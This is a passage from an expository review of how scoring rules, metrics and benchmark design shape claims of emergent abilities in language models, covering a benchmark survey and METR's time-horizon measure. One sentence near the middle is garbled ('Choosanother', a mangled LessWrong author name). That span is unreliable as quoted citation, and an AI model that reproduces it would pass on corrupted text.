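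Researchers can test how much a claim depends on one of these choices by varying that choice and keeping the model outputs fixed. The scoring rule and the horizontal axis are the easiest to vary, because anyone with the saved outputs can rescore them or redraw the plot. If the probabilities were saved too, they can also compute the loss. Researchers can lower the resolution by using a random subset of the questions, but raising it requires new questions or new samples. If several runs exist, they can compare the average, the most common result and a single run. They can also split the existing questions into groups, but a new prompt always requires new outputs.

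*From Approximation to Emergence* explains why the split can matter. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, and five models of increasing size get 0%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60% of them right. On the easy half they score 60%, 45%, 30%, 30% and 30%, perhaps because larger models begin to overthink simple questions. The overall scores are 30%, 30%, 30%, 37.5% and 45%, which stay flat and then rise even though scores on the hard questions increased evenly.

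If the jump disappears when only the scoring changes, the model can't be the reason, because its outputs are the same. If the jump remains, the case for a change in the model is stronger. This test depends on the quality of the second score, though, and a Brier score can improve just because models hedge more. Researchers should therefore explain what the second score measures, and not choose it only because it is smooth.

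Baherwani and colleagues report nearly every measurement choice. They define the point of emergence as the earliest training step at which the correct token is the model's top prediction. Because they can test the model only at the steps where they saved a copy, they place this point halfway between the first copy that succeeds and the one before it. They report the point separately for ten seeds at each model size. The score is as harsh as multiple-choice grade, but readers know exactly how it is defined and how precise the timing can be.

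### Emergence relative to a stated measurement

*From Approximation to Emergence* builds some of these choices into its definition of an "ability observable", A_s(λ), which is the average score of a model at scale s on problems drawn under a condition λ, such as the number of digits or the variety of tasks in training. The definition includes the sequence of models, the distribution of problems and the metric. An observable is an "emergence candidate" if every model's curve is smooth in λ but, as s increases, the curves approach a limit that changes sharply near a critical value of λ.

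For example, suppose the critical value is 0.5 and the curves are S-shaped. A model at scale 10 might score 27% at λ = 0.4 and 73% at λ = 0.6, while a model at scale 100 scores nearly 0% and nearly 100% at those values. The transition narrows as models grow and becomes a step in the limit.

This definition avoids Loftus's problem, because a continuous, strictly increasing rescaling of the score can change how steep a curve is but always leaves a step in the limit as a step. Researchers can also test it by measuring how fast the transition narrows. The 2022 graphs don't provide this evidence, because they plot the score against scale itself for a handful of models and show no narrowing.

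But the scoring rule can still produce the step. If a test counts answers whose hidden score is above a cutoff, and the hidden scores bunch together as models grow, the share of passes will approach a step function with no new mechanism involved. The book therefore calls such cases only candidates. It reserves "mechanistic emergence" for cases in which the internal mechanism becomes qualitatively different, and it calls for evidence from interventions. The definition also omits two of the five choices. It leaves out resolution because it uses the exact average over all possible problems, and seeds because it assumes one model at each scale. If some runs learn the task and others don't, A_s(λ) depends on the seed.

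### What 445 benchmarks report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark makers justify such choices. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences for benchmarks of language models, then used a language model to discard the clearly irrelevant ones. From the rest, 29 experts selected 445 articles and recorded how each one defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

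The review found that exact matching was the most common scoring method. It was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else. About a fifth gave partial credit, but fewer than one in a hundred used only that. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

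These percentages are approximate because many of the questions required judgment. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

The Stanford group found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities listed for BIG-Bench appear under exact match or multiple-choice grade. If four fifths of all benchmarks use exact matching, that share may not be far above what ordinary usage would produce, which makes it less impressive. The comparison is loose because the review counts whole benchmarks, many of which use several metrics, and BIG-Bench may not be typical. It does not affect the Stanford results that came from rescoring the same outputs.

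The review's example, GSM8K, shows how a score can rise for a reason unrelated to the construct. Its makers present it as a test of informal reasoning, but school math problems also require reading comprehension and correct arithmetic. A model that sets up every problem correctly but miscalculates every answer scores zero. If models learn to multiply reliably at a certain size, their GSM8K scores could rise sharply at that size even if their reasoning improved steadily. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates.

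They also recommend defining the construct precisely, sampling questions that represent it, checking for questions that leaked into training data, and justifying the choice of metric. Their checklist doesn't include scoring the same outputs with a second metric, which would take very little extra work.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the measure of task length behind the growth forecasts described earlier, starts from results that are pass or fail and turns them into a continuous quantity. It has become one of the most cited measures of AI progress. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI that predicts its chance of success from that time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

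log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5.

Choosanother success rate gives a very different length. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, reports METR's result for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two numbers imply that β is about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. The same curve gives it a 27% chance on an eight-hour task and, by a long extrapolation, a 99% horizon of about half a minute. The choice of success rate also changes the measured progress between models. From OpenAI's earlier o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half, from 92 to 137 minutes, but the 80% horizon grew by only a quarter,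 from 20 to 25 minutes. Somebody who can easily check the work and discard failures may care about the 50% figure, while somebody who has to rely on every result needs a success rate much higher than 80%.

An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours to a large extent reliably solves some two-hour tasks and reliably fails others, rather than having an even chance on each. Human completion time can't distinguish the two groups. METR runs each AI several times on each task. If the runs were independent, with success rates given by the fitted curve, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

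The vertical axis of METR's graph is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the graph. For some AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's margins of error.

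The same analysis estimates each AI's ability without converting it to minutes. When shifted and stretched, these estimates almost coincide with METR's points on the logarithmic graph. The results are therefore equally compatible with ability that grows roughly linearly over time and with task length that grows exponentially. One good reason to use minutes is that people understand them and pay for them. But the exponential growth is in task length, and the test results don't establish that ability grows exponentially too.

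The test is least precise for the strongest models. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months before. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. Human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

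*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by changing only the estimates of human time and keeping the AIs' results. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore better supported than any single horizon, although the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the available data can't rule out.

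The horizontal axis is the release date, so the graph shows the pace of the whole industry and can't show whether an ability appears at a particular scale. Each point is a single trained model, and nobody outside the companies can find out how much a different random seed would have changed the result. These limits matter less for METR than they did for the 2022 survey, because METR is tracking the systems that companies release rather than studying the effects of scale.

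The hardest question about the time horizon is what ability it measures. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts well whether AIs can do it. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time predicted this poorly on the video understanding tasks METR tried, and in a later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful,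 and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software tasks with an automatic check are also the easiest for developers to train on, so a long time horizon on them is weak evidence of ability at research work that nobody can check quickly.
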